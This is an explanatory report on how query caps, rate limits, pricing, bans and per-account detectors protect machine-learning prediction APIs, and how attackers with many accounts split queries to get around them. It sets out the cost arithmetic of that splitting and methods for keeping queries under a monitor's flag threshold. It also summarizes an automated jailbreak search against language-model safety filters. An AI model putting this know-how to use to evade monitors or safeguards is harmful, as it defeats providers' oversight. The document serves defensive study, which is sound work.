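# Rate limits and query budgets against attackers with many accounts

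## Why providers limit queries, and what the limits assume

A prediction API (application programming interface) is an online service that runs a machine-learning model on a user's input and returns the model's answer. The model stays on the provider's computers. The input may be a photograph and the answer a one-word label, or the input may be a question and the answer several pages of text. Each input a user sends is a query. Users normally open an account first, and the provider counts queries per account, partly for billing and partly to keep one customer from crowding out the rest. A query budget is the number of queries an account may send, in total or within some period. A rate limit is a budget per unit of time, such as sixty queries a minute.

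Budgets also serve as a defense. An outsider attacking a model through its prediction API sees only its answers and has to collect many of them to learn anything useful. If the provider cuts off each account early enough, the attacker should run out of queries before the attack works. This reasoning assumes that each attacker has only one account.

### What an attacker can do with answers alone

Someone who holds a copy of a neural network can calculate its gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and use it to find an input that the model gets wrong. An attacker who can only query a prediction API has no gradient and must work by trial and error. Some services return a confidence score for every possible label, and these scores move a little with every change to the input. Others return only the top label, which makes the attack harder.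 Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that the label typically changes only when the input crosses or nears the model's decision boundary, the border between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. Queries far from the border all return the same label, so the attacker learns very little from them.

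In an evasion attack, the attacker queries a model repeatedly to find a slightly altered input that the model gets wrong. For example, the attacker starts with a photograph that the model labels correctly, alters it, submits it, and uses the answer to choose the next alteration. Images are the usual test case, but *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) also mentions spam filters, where a user cannot inspect the filter but can see which messages it marks as spam.

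An attacker who sees only labels needs some way to tell whether an alteration helped, since the label usually stays the same. One family of methods, called ray search, measures how far the image must be altered before the label flips. The attacker picks a pattern in which every pixel goes either up or down by the same amount, then searches for the strength at which the pattern flips the label, halving the interval of possible strengths with each query. Next the attacker reverses the pattern in one block of pixels and measures again, keeping the new pattern if the label flips at a lower strength. The search ends when the strength is low enough to count as a slight change, or when the queries run out.

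In 2026 such a search takes on the order of a thousand queries. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, attacked a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They aimed for a difficult kind of mistake, one particular wrong label chosen in advance, and changed no pixel by more than 3 percent of its range. Within 5,000 queries they succeeded on 81 percent of 1,000 images, and successful runs averaged about 1,600 queries. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, they succeeded on 40 percent, and successful runs averaged about 1,200 queries, but pixels could change by up to 20 percent. Both averages leave out the failed runs, so an attacker actually uses more queries per success.

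An attacker who will settle for any wrong label needs far fewer queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fooled an ImageNet classifier on 97.5 percent of their test photographs within 1,000 queries, and half of the successes took 36 queries or fewer. In 2019, Shi, Hsu and Bishop, in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, put boundary-following label-only attacks at 10,000 queries or more. A year later, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, gave a range from a thousand to a million. A query budget that seemed strict against those older attacks may be too loose today.

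Model extraction instead aims to copy the model. The attacker picks or writes queries, sends them, stores each one with its answer, and uses these pairs to train their own model, the surrogate, to answer in the same way. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Distillation becomes model extraction when the owner of the first model has not given permission. The attacker's access is ordinary too. In *Caliber* (2026), the attacker is a subscriber whose traffic overlaps in volume and content with that of legitimate heavy users.

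*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the formal study of model copying to 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models, decision trees and small neural networks through their prediction APIs. The linear case shows why copying is possible. A linear model multiplies each of *d* input numbers by a weight and adds a constant, so it has *d* + 1 unknowns. If the service returns exact scores, *d* + 1 well-chosen queries give *d* + 1 equations, and solving them recovers the model. No one can solve for the billions of parameters of a language model this way, so the attacker accepts a surrogate that behaves like the original on the tasks that matter.

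Published experiments on language models in 2026 use roughly 1,000 to 10,000 queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used six extraction methods to copy an open model with 70 billion parameters, starting from a model with 8 billion. With 1,000 queries, the copies averaged between 56 and 61 percent on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers then reran four of the methods with 100 and with 10,000 queries. As the number of queries increased, accuracy barely changed for the plainest method, rose slightly for another and fell for the other two.

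That result makes it hard to estimate damage from the query count, but it may be partly due to the set-up. A capable 8-billion-parameter model could probably do much of what the tests required before it received any answers. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about how many queries it takes to transfer an ability that the surrogate lacks. The campaigns that providers reported in 2026 were far larger than any of these research budgets.

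The queries in an evasion attack closely resemble one another, because each is a small variation on the last. In model extraction, the queries can be as varied as the attacker likes, and the attacker can often write all of them before seeing any answer. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes extraction traffic as many queries that look plausible individually and suspicious only in bulk.

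### What a query budget promises

Altered inputs that fool a model almost always exist, but a provider can still hope that attackers will not find them in time. With a query budget, the provider can state that hope as a claim that no attacker making at most *q* queries succeeds with probability above *p*. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) likewise considers how hard such inputs are to find rather than whether they exist, and therefore defines an attacker by the number of queries it needs.

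*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) made the claim precise for binary classifiers. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows both the task and the learning algorithm. Only the specific training data are secret. The attacker may send at most *q* queries, choosing each one based on earlier answers, and must then commit to a rule for altering inputs.

A counting argument limits this attacker's chance of success. A series of *q* yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^*q* ways, so an attacker with a fixed strategy ends up with one of at most 2^*q* rules. If any single rule works against at most a fraction *s* of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^*q* × *s*, which is the *p* of the claim. For example, if *s* is about one in a billion, or 2^−30, a budget of 10 queries keeps the attacker's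 chance below one in a million. With 30 queries the bound reaches 1, so the attacker might still fail but the provider has no guarantee of it.

Some guarantees weaken more slowly. Shi and colleagues combined many simple classifiers, each trained on a secret random regrouping of the labels, and proved a bound whose error term grows only in proportion to the number of queries and shrinks exponentially as the provider adds classifiers. A provider could therefore absorb a thousand times more queries by adding relatively few classifiers. The proof relies on an unproven assumption about how hard the simple classifiers are to attack, which the researchers supported with experiments on CIFAR-10. More seriously, the proof covers only attackers who fix all their queries before they see any answer, while ray search uses earlier answers to choose later queries.

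For the models that companies actually sell, no one has a theorem of this kind, and *p* comes from watching known attacks run. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Yuan and colleagues gives such a curve. Their attack succeeded on 14 percent of images within 500 queries, 31 percent within 1,000, 70 percent within 3,000 and 81 percent within 5,000. A provider who looked at this curve might settle on 500 queries per account and expect to hold the attack to about one image in seven. An attacker with ten such accounts has 5,000 queries and is back at 81 percent. (Hardening the model itself did more than any of these budgets. When the researchers attacked classifiers that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples, they succeeded on fewer than 6 percent of images even with all 5,000 queries.)

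The definitions are based on an attacker's total queries, but the provider counts queries per account. An attacker with *k* accounts and a budget of *q* on each can send *k* × *q* queries, so a per-account budget supports the claim at *q* only when *k* is 1. Otherwise the provider needs some other reason to believe that *k* is small. The attacker can split a search across accounts without changing technique, because the same model answers every account and the record of the search is on the attacker's own computer, so any account can send the next query. Combining the answers from several accounts is called pooling.

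Researchers who design defenses know that an attacker may use many accounts. The defense in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) depends on the provider being able to tie an attacker's activity to one stable identifier, such as an account. *ADAGE* (2025), which protects models that work on networks of linked data, examines the queries of one user at a time, and its designers concede that an attacker may spread queries over several users to avoid detection. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who owns many accounts, moves to another when the provider bans one, and keeps the partial results.

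### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists had already met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where independently owned machines share work without a central operator. These networks guard against dishonest machines through redundancy, for example by keeping a file on several machines so that no single one can destroy it. In 2002, John Douceur pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* that this fails if the several machines are really one machine under several names. He distinguished the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, the name by which others know it. He called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman diagnosed with what psychiatrists now call dissociative identity disorder. For prediction APIs, a Sybil attacker is one actor who controls many accounts that look like separate users.

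Douceur asked how a machine could tell strangers apart if no trusted authority vouched that each identity belonged to a different entity. The machine's only direct method is to set every identity a task that one entity could not perform for two identities at once, such as a time-limited puzzle that takes a known amount of computation. Douceur proved that such tests fail in two ways. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass under ρ names, so if an old phone can solve the puzzle in time, a server a thousand times as fast can claim a thousand identities. And if the tests take place at different times, an attacker with only the phone can claim any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another, each under a new name.

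Vouching does not fix the scheme. If the network admits any newcomer for whom enough existing members vouch, an attacker who holds that many identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Douceur concluded that, without an authority, a network can shut out false identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and the number of members who must vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number of bad participants in the whole system. He considered these conditions neither reasonable to assume nor possible to bring about on a large scale.

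The provider of a prediction API is in a better position than a machine in such a network because it runs the service, decides who gets an account, and can demand credentials. Douceur's result allows for this kind of central control and shows how much depends on it. In practice, most providers rely on email addresses, phone numbers or payment cards issued by other organizations, which may never have promised to issue only one per person. Douceur warned about this kind of reliance. One storage network of his day identified its machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on the bodies that allocate addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the internet, unrelated to storage, would have removed much of the protection this gave.

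An attacker can reuse the computing power that solved one puzzle to solve the next, but a fee paid for one account cannot pay for another. Richer attackers can still get more accounts, but they have to pay for each one. Chen and colleagues evaluated their defense on this basis, letting the attacker open any number of accounts and assuming that each had some practical cost. They judged the defense by how many accounts the attacker would lose before the attack succeeded. A limit of this kind makes the attack more expensive without ruling it out. The expense depends on the identity cost, which is everything an attacker spends to obtain one usable account.

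Whether a query limit protects a model therefore depends on how splitting queries across accounts affects each kind of limit and detector, whether the provider can still recognize the accounts as one attacker's, and how much an identity would have to cost before a per-account limit constrains the attacker again.

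## Caps, rate limits, prices and bans, and the arithmetic of splitting queries

A provider can cap an account's total queries, limit how fast they arrive, charge more per query as the volume grows, or ban the account after too many suspicious queries. An attacker can get past any of these limits by paying for more accounts. To calculate how much the attacker must pay, let *Q* be the number of queries the attack needs, *p* the price of one query and *c* the identity cost.

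### Total caps

Under a total cap, the provider refuses an account's queries once it has sent *B* of them. Companies that sell access to large language models usually state the cap in money. The usage tiers in Anthropic's *Rate limits*, as they stood in November 2026, are an example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, places each customer organization in a tier according to its history and standing. Each tier has a monthly spending cap and several limits per minute. Some of these limits count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For one model, Claude Opus 5.5, the standard limits are:

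| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2 million | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10 million | 2 million |

Even on the Start tier, one account can send many queries. If each query costs one cent and returns 400 tokens (about 300 words), the output limit allows 1,000 queries a minute, and the account reaches $500 after 50,000 queries, or 50 minutes. Most extraction experiments published in 2026 used 10,000 queries or fewer. Anthropic's stated reasons for its limits include preventing abuse, sharing capacity fairly and protecting customers from accidental overspending. It also starts some new organizations on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud.

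An attacker who needs more queries than one account may send opens ⌈*Q*/*B*⌉ accounts, where the brackets mean rounding up. The whole attack then costs

*pQ* + *c*·⌈*Q*/*B*⌉

For a large attack this comes to about *p* + *c*/*B* per query, so the cap adds only *c*/*B*. The previous section's attacker got past a cap of 500 queries per account by using ten accounts. If each account costs $1, the cap adds $10 to the bill, or 0.2 cents per query.

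If the cap is *S* dollars, an account can send *S*/*p* queries, and the identity cost raises the attacker's bill by the fraction *c*/*S*. With a cap of $500 and an identity cost of $5, that is 1 percent. The provider can raise this fraction by lowering the cap, but a lower cap also turns away honest customers who need more than it allows. Tiers reduce this problem by giving established customers higher caps.

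How a customer moves up a tier therefore matters to the attacker too. At OpenAI, organizations move up by buying credit. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, total purchases of $5, $100 and $500 unlock monthly limits of $500, $5,000 and $200,000. Credit is prepayment for queries, so an attacker who planned to spend the money anyway loses little by paying early, unless OpenAI bans the account before the credit runs out. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically, and according to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase will move a customer up. An attacker who wants a high-tier account there has to build up a record of use, and the time this takes is part of *c*.

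### Rate limits and the token bucket

Anthropic enforces its limits per minute with the token bucket, an algorithm that engineers also use to control traffic on computer networks. The tokens in its name are permits to send, and have nothing to do with fragments of text. It works as follows:

1. The server keeps a bucket for each account, which can hold at most *m* permits.
2. It adds permits at a steady rate *r* and throws away any that would overfill the bucket.
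3. When a query arrives, the server checks whether the bucket holds enough permits for it. A query may use up one permit, or one for each token of text.
4. If there are enough, the server removes them and answers the query. If not, it refuses the query and leaves the bucket as it was.

If an account's bucket holds at most *m* permits and gains *r* per second, the account can send at most *m* + *rT* queries in any *T* seconds. With a bucket that holds 60 permits and gains one per second, an account that has been idle can send 60 queries at once and then one per second, which makes 120 in the first minute and 60 in each minute after that. A smaller bucket allows smaller bursts. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

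The spending cap, by contrast, resets in full on the first day of each month, which makes it a rate limit with a very long period. An attacker with enough patience can stay under it with one account, but most attackers have a deadline. A copied model loses value as better ones come out, and an evasion attack has to finish before the provider updates the classifier.

If the limit is *r* queries a day and the attacker has *D* days, each account can send about *rD* queries, so the attacker needs *Q*/(*rD*) accounts, rounded up. At 1,000 queries a day per account, sending a million queries takes 1,000 accounts to finish in a day, 34 in a month and 3 in a year. In the cost formula, *rD* replaces *B*, so the rate limit adds *c*/(*rD*) to the price of each query.

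A well-documented case of splitting comes from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest. Teams sent their answers to a test server for scoring, and the rules allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015. A single account was limited to fewer than 50 submissions in that period, so the team needed at least five accounts to reach 200. But it needed more than 20 accounts, at two submissions each, to make the more than 40 submissions it sent in five days in March.

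The extra submissions let the team test many slightly different models and keep the one that happened to score best. The organizers described this as a small but potentially significant advantage. They noticed the irregularities on May 14, after more than five months, and asked the team to stay out of the contest for a year. The team apologized for what it called a mistake.

### Prices that rise with volume

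A provider can charge more for each additional query instead of refusing queries. Small customers then pay little, and anyone who sends a million queries from one account pays a great deal.

Let *t*(*q*) be the total that one account pays for *q* queries. An attacker who needs *Q* queries and sends *q* from each account uses *Q*/*q* accounts. Each account costs *c*, plus *t*(*q*) for its queries, so the attacker pays *Q* × (*c* + *t*(*q*))/*q* in total. Since *Q* is fixed, the attacker picks the *q* that minimizes (*c* + *t*(*q*))/*q*, the average cost per query including the cost of the account.

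Suppose an account's first 1,000 queries cost $0.01 each and every later one costs $0.10. An attacker who sends a million queries from one account pays $10 for the first 1,000 and $99,900 for the rest, or $99,910 in total. With 1,000 accounts, the attacker pays $1 for each account and $10 for its queries, or $11,000 in total. This is the cheapest split, because fewer queries per account would require buying more accounts, and more would mean paying $0.10 for each extra query. Splitting saves money as long as an account costs less than $90, which is the discount on its first 1,000 queries.

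A smoothly rising price does no better. Suppose *t*(*q*) = *uq* + *vq*², so the total grows with the square of the volume. The average cost of a query is *u* + *c*/*q* + *vq*, which reaches its minimum of *u* + 2√(*vc*) at *q* = √(*c*/*v*). With *u* at $0.01, *v* at $0.000001 and *c* at $1, a million queries from one account would cost $1.01 million. The attacker pays least, $12,000, by sending 1,000 queries from each account.

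The lowest average cost per query does not depend on the attack's size, *Q*, so the attacker's bill grows only in proportion to *Q*, however steeply the provider's prices climb. Making accounts more expensive raises the surcharge less than proportionally. If the identity cost rises from $1 to $4, the surcharge only doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 cents per query.

Large honest customers who use only one account pay the high prices, and these are the customers a provider most wants to keep. Unsurprisingly, Anthropic and OpenAI do the opposite in their published tiers, which allow more usage to customers who have used or bought more.

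### Flat-rate subscriptions

Many people pay for a language model by monthly subscription instead of by the query. Queries within the allowance cost nothing extra, so *p* is zero. The identity cost *c* now includes the subscription fee, and the total cost is *c*·⌈*Q*/*B*⌉. This makes *c*/*B*, which was a small surcharge under pay-per-query pricing, the whole price of a query.

Suppose a plan costs $20 a month and allows 10,000 queries. An attacker who wanted a million queries in a month would need 100 subscriptions, which would cost $2,000, or 0.2 cents per query. If the provider instead charged one cent per query, the same million queries would cost $10,000. A provider can afford a generous allowance if most subscribers leave much of it unused, but an attacker will use all of it.

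Lowering the allowance raises the attacker's price per query, but it also affects the honest subscribers who use the service most, and they do run into such limits. Threads on the OpenAI community forum from September and October 2026 discuss weekly allowances on plans that cost $100 and $200, and the title of one is about using up a weekly coding limit in eight hours. An account that keeps hitting its limit may belong to an attacker or to an honest programmer who uses the service heavily.

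### Bans after flagged queries

Caps, rate limits and prices apply to all queries alike, but a ban rule counts only the queries that an automated monitor flags as forbidden or suspicious. If the provider bans an account after *s* flagged queries, and the monitor flags a share *f* of the attacker's queries, each account lasts for about *s*/*f* queries and the attacker needs *fQ*/*s* accounts. The ban therefore acts as a total cap with *B* = *s*/*f*, and it adds *cf*/*s* to the cost of each query.

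A ban's great advantage over an ordinary cap is that *f* is much lower for honest users. Suppose the monitor flags one in 1,000 honest queries and half of the attacker's, and the provider bans an account after ten flags. An honest account then lasts about 10,000 queries, and an attacker's account lasts about 20. A uniform cap would stop both at the same number of queries. The provider still has to let old flags expire, or it will eventually ban all its heaviest honest users.

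OpenAI's *Safety checks* outlines the company's rule for GPT-5, which sorts requests by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organization loses access to the model. Under a similar rule in *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI temporarily revokes access to its strongest cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges that it may sometimes flag legitimate security research.

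Many of OpenAI's customers build products for their own users. OpenAI asks these developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. It also tells them that blocking works only if they stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so the developers face the Sybil problem too.

For years, researchers compared evasion attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this misses the attacker's main expense. Their attacker wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter, and the monitor is the filter itself, so any query that it classifies as forbidden counts as flagged. Ordinary queries cost next to nothing, but a flagged one brings the account closer to suspension. They therefore proposed adding up the two kinds separately:

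cost = (all queries) × *c*₀ + (flagged queries) × *c*_flagged

In one experiment, five existing label-only attacks queried an ImageNet classifier, and a query was flagged if it returned the label the attacker wanted to escape. Between 50 and 84 percent of the queries were flagged. Even the attack that needed the fewest queries, typically 328, drew 244 flags.

Much of this comes from the halving searches that locate the decision boundary, since about half of the trials land on the forbidden side. Finding the boundary among 1,000 possible strengths this way takes ten queries and produces about five flags. If the attacker starts on the permitted side and moves toward the boundary in small steps, the search may take 1,000 queries but produces only one flag. Taking large steps first and small ones afterward requires at most about 63 queries and produces at most two flags. The title refers to a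 puzzle with the same solution, that of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

With searches of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the attacks needed more queries overall. An attack that limits the change to any single pixel needed 2 to 3.5 times as many queries as before, while attacks that limit the overall distance between the two images needed 350 to 1,420 times as many.

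Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an ordinary one. The researchers estimated this ratio from social networks' published rules. Facebook, for example, let users upload up to 1,000 photos to an album but blocked them from posting for a day after seven violations. From figures like these, they estimated that one flagged query is as bad as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. In that range, the single-pixel attack is clearly worthwhile. The case for their stealthiest overall-distance attack is less clear. On a typical ImageNet picture, it avoids about 340 flagged queries but adds about 1.1 million ordinary ones, so it is worthwhile only if one flagged query is worse than about 3,300 ordinary ones.

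They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack took 225 queries per picture, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified one took 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform allowed seven violations per account, an attacker would need 25 accounts per picture with the original attack and 12 with the modified one. The modified attack made over a third more queries (*Q*), but the share flagged (*f*) fell from 76 to 25 percent, so the number of accounts needed (*fQ*/*s*) fell by more than half.

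These numbers date from 2023. The attack in the previous section that uses the fewest queries often succeeds within 36, so six accounts with seven violations each would often be enough even if the monitor flagged every query.

Bans can still be very expensive for attackers who need many flagged queries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, developed an automated search for prompts that get past the safety filters of commercial language models. According to its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the search took 660,000 queries and about $330 against one company's filter, and 800,000 queries and about $210 against another's. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and noted that an ordinary account would probably have lost access.

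The cost formula shows how much the exemption was worth. If a monitor had flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider had banned accounts after ten flags, the search would have needed 33,000 accounts. At $1 each, the accounts would have cost 100 times as much as the queries. With only a cap of 50,000 queries per account, the search would have needed 14 accounts.

### Attacks that run in parallel and attacks that run in sequence

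An attacker can usually write extraction queries in advance, so a thousand accounts can send them in parallel and finish in a thousandth of the time one account would need.

In an evasion attack, any account can continue the search where another stopped, but each query has to wait for the previous answer. At one second per answer, a search of 1,600 queries, about the average for the CIFAR-10 attack in the previous section, takes at least 27 minutes however many accounts the attacker has. If the provider allows each account 100 queries a day, a single account needs 16 days, while 16 accounts taking turns finish in 27 minutes. The formula *Q*/(*rD*) still holds for such a search, as long as *D* is no shorter than the time needed to run the queries in sequence.

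Many evasion attacks also contain long stretches of queries that can run in parallel. Debenedetti and colleagues broke down how each attack uses its queries. HopSkipJump used more than 90 percent of them on single checks, mostly to test many random changes around the same point and estimate from the results which way to move. None of those checks depends on another, so an attacker could send each one from a different account. The remaining queries locate the boundary one step at a time. RayS, the attack with 328 queries, used 64 percent of its queries to locate the boundary and the rest to check one new pattern after another, so it has to run almost entirely in sequence.

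An attacker who tries to avoid flags also gives up some of this speed. Someone who approaches the boundary in small steps has to see each answer before taking the next step, because sending all the steps at once would trigger many flags. This search triggers fewer flags but takes more queries overall, which lowers *fQ*/*s* and raises *Q*/(*rD*). If a provider combines a cap, a rate limit and a ban, the attacker needs enough accounts for whichever requires the most.

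### A cap on all users together

One kind of cap limits the total number of queries from all users in a given period. Ten accounts then draw on the same total as one, so the provider can promise, without assuming anything about how many accounts an attacker has, that no attacker sends more than *q* queries.

A cap on total queries has to be large enough for the honest users. If they send 10 million queries a day, an evasion attack of 5,000 queries is 0.05 percent of the traffic. Because demand varies, the cap needs some slack, and even 1 percent is enough for 20 such attacks. A total cap can constrain an attacker only where legitimate demand is small, as on a contest's test server.

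An attacker can also use up the cap on total queries to shut out honest users. If the cap is *G* and each account may send *B* queries, this takes *G*/*B* accounts, and the provider then has to refuse everyone until the period ends. It costs the attacker about *G* × (*p* + *c*/*B*), where *p* is the price per query and *c* is the cost of an account. The queries can be meaningless, since they only need to count toward the cap.

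In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a planned web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. Websites ask a user's browser for reports that each reveal a little about that user, so the browser keeps a privacy budget, which caps how much the reports may reveal. The original design gave each site a separate budget. The researchers proved that one site could then learn more than its budget allowed, by an amount that grows with the number of sites, even if the sites do not cooperate. They concluded that the browser has to enforce one global budget for all sites together.

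But any website can ask for reports, and domain names are easy to register. An attacker can send a visitor through a series of domains, each of which uses its full allowance. In an example from the paper, the global budget is 4 and each site may use 0.5, so eight domains can exhaust the budget in one visit. For the rest of the budget period, which might be a week, honest shops get empty reports from that browser.

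Tholoniat and colleagues found that the obvious remedies fail. A limit on the number of requests either obstructs honest sites or is loose enough for attackers to stay under it. A limit on how fast the budget drains stops sudden attacks but not slow ones. Their solution ties use of the budget to the user's actions. Each site has a quota, and one action, such as a click, can open new quotas for only two or three domains. To drain the budgets of many browsers, an attacker therefore needs many real people to visit and click. The draft standard has since adopted the method.

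The browser can do this because it has access to the user's clicks, and the design assumes that real people make them. A prediction API receives only queries, and an attacker can produce as many of those as the budget allows. The provider can still reserve part of the total for each account so that no account can use up the others' shares. An attacker with many accounts then gets many reserved shares, and their number again depends on the identity cost.

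## Detectors that judge each account by its own queries

A ban rule depends on a monitor that can tell bad queries from good ones. Extraction queries look suspicious only in bulk, so a monitor for extraction has to judge many of them together. A per-account detector does this separately for each account.

These detectors assume that people who copy a model send different queries from people who use it. Customers of a traffic-sign classifier send pictures of traffic signs, and common signs turn up more often than rare ones. Attackers usually have few such pictures, because the provider keeps its training data private. They also want answers that reveal as much as possible about the model. In research on image classifiers, variation attacks start with a few real images and alter the pixels in whatever direction seems most informative. The Knockoff Nets attack sends photographs from a large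 public collection, and data-free attacks train a network to generate images from scratch. The resulting queries should have a different distribution from honest ones, meaning that they contain different kinds of inputs in different proportions.

### PRADA

*PRADA* (2018), by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, introduced the first general detector of this kind for neural networks. It relies on the fact that distances between points picked at random from a box nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The researchers expected distances between honest queries to follow much the same pattern. In a variation attack, the attacker changes each image by a set amount, so many queries lie at the same distance from an earlier one and the curve has spikes.

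For each account, PRADA works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the new query.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new query to the account's stored queries with the same label, and records the smallest distance.
3. If that distance is large enough, PRADA stores the new query too. The cut-off is the average of the smallest distances among the stored queries minus one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. Leaving out near-duplicates keeps the store small.
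4. Once the account has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA discards any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
5. It applies the Shapiro–Wilk test to the rest. The test gives a number between 0 and 1, and a low number means that the distances fit a normal distribution badly.
6. If the number is below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm. The provider chooses the threshold by trying the detector on honest traffic.

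Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two small image classifiers. On handwritten digits, it raised no false alarms and detected two variation attacks after 120 and 130 queries. Both attacks opened with 100 real images, so PRADA detected them within 30 queries of the switch to altered images. It took 5,560 queries to detect another attack, which opened with 5,000 random images.

PRADA had more trouble with German traffic signs. With the threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms, it missed one of four attacks. At a higher threshold it caught that attack after 440 queries, but raised false alarms in 0.1 percent of blocks of 50 honest queries. An honest customer who sends 6,000 queries goes through 120 such blocks, so up to 12 percent of such customers could face a false alarm. This figure leaves out self-driving cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. Their pictures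 are so alike that the higher threshold set off many false alarms.

These results are now dated, partly because attackers have other sources of queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA catches variation attacks but misses Knockoff Nets and data-free attacks. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) measured the gap on a CIFAR-10 classifier. With 500 queries from each account, PRADA caught at least 94 percent of the accounts running variation attacks and fewer than 5 percent of those running Knockoff Nets. With 100 queries, it caught no accounts of either kind.

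An attacker who knows how PRADA works can add dummy queries that make the distances look normal. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding an attack of 1,600 queries on the digit classifier this way would take at least 14,274 dummies, and they found such queries hard to construct. They conceded that an attacker with enough accounts could also defeat PRADA by splitting the queries among them. Since PRADA tests an account only after more than 100 distances, 16 accounts could send 100 queries each without triggering the test. At one cent per query, the dummies would cost $143, so splitting is cheaper if each of the 15 extra accounts costs less than about $9.50.

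### Other measures of an account

A provider can also estimate how much of the model an account has already learned. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) does this for decision trees, which put an input through a series of tests until it reaches a final branch, or leaf. (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service.) The paper's monitor can train its own tree on the account's queries and answers, then compare how well that tree and the original classify a set of labeled examples. Or it can draw a box around the account's queries in each leaf and calculate how much of the original tree's input space the boxes cover.

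The monitor can score several accounts together in the same way. In one test, ten accounts attacked the same tree at once. After 1,000 queries from each, the coverage measure was 28 percent for one account, 51 percent for three together and 69 percent for five. An alarm set at 50 percent per account would have missed an attacker who already had most of the tree.

Choosing which accounts to combine is difficult because 10,000 accounts form about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible groups of five. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore start with the account whose queries have revealed the most, then repeatedly add the account that contributes the most new information until the group is complete, which takes about 50,000 checks. This method finds accounts whose queries together reveal a lot, whether or not the accounts cooperate, so five unrelated busy customers could score as high as one attacker's five accounts.

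HODA, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' detector, measures how hard each query is for the classifier. The provider keeps copies of the classifier from several stages of its training. A query is easy if even the early copies give it the same label as the finished classifier, and hard if only the late ones do. Most normal images are easy, but few of an attacker's are. HODA counts an account's queries at each level of difficulty and raises an alarm if the pattern differs too much from that of normal images. It stores only 11 numbers per account, while PRADA has to store images.

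With 100 queries per account, HODA caught all the simulated attackers, including those using Knockoff Nets, and flagged 0.02 percent of the simulated honest users. But those honest users all sent images from the classifier's own test set. Real customers would send more varied queries, so false alarms would probably rise.

*SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) detects closely similar queries within an account, and the provider cancels accounts that send too many of them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that this does not work against Knockoff Nets, whose query photographs need not resemble one another.

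### Detecting extraction from language models

On text, the image detectors do about as well as picking accounts at random. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* tested PRADA and SEAT on language-model queries in 2026. PRADA flagged 51.6 percent of honest users and 49.0 percent of attackers, and SEAT flagged 14.3 percent of honest users and 15.0 percent of attackers.

Their own detector compares a window of queries with a sample of past honest traffic. A small language model first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then calculates the average similarity between pairs of queries inside the window, between pairs inside the honest sample, and between queries in the window and queries in the sample. It adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third. If the window and the sample have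 the same distribution, the result is close to zero. The detector needs no examples of attacks. To set the threshold, the provider compares batches of honest queries with one another and takes the value that 95 percent of the comparisons stay below.

The researchers tested this on 14 pairings of extraction queries with honest ones. With windows of 1,500 queries, the detector flagged every window made up entirely of attack queries and 0.3 percent of the honest ones. On five of those pairings, it still flagged nearly all the pure attack windows when they held only 100 queries. So an attacker who split 1,000 extraction queries over ten accounts, and did nothing else, would probably lose all ten.

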